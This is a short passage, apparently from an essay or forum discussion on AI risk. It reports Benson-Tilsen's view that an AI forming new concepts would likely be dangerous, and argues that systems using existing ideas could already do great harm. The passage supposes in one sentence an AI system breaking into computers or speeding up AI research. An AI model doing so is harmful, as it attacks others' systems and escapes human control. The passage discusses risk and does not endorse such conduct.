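Benson-Tilsen mainly replied to the commenter that he had never called the lack of new concepts an obstacle. He said that a system that formed them would probably have other properties "that make it scary". On his account, people reshape their ideas using the same thing that lets them work out how to do what nobody has done before. A model that began to reshape its ideas would probably be close to working out how to do such things in every field at once.

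This is a good reason to watch for new concepts, but their absence is much less reassuring. A system that breaks into computers or speeds up AI research using existing ideas can do great harm without producing any new concepts. If Demski is right about research, such a system could also shorten the wait for one that does produce them. Someone who thinks deep understanding has only a small chance of arriving by 2030 can therefore still think it quite likely that AI will be dangerous by then.
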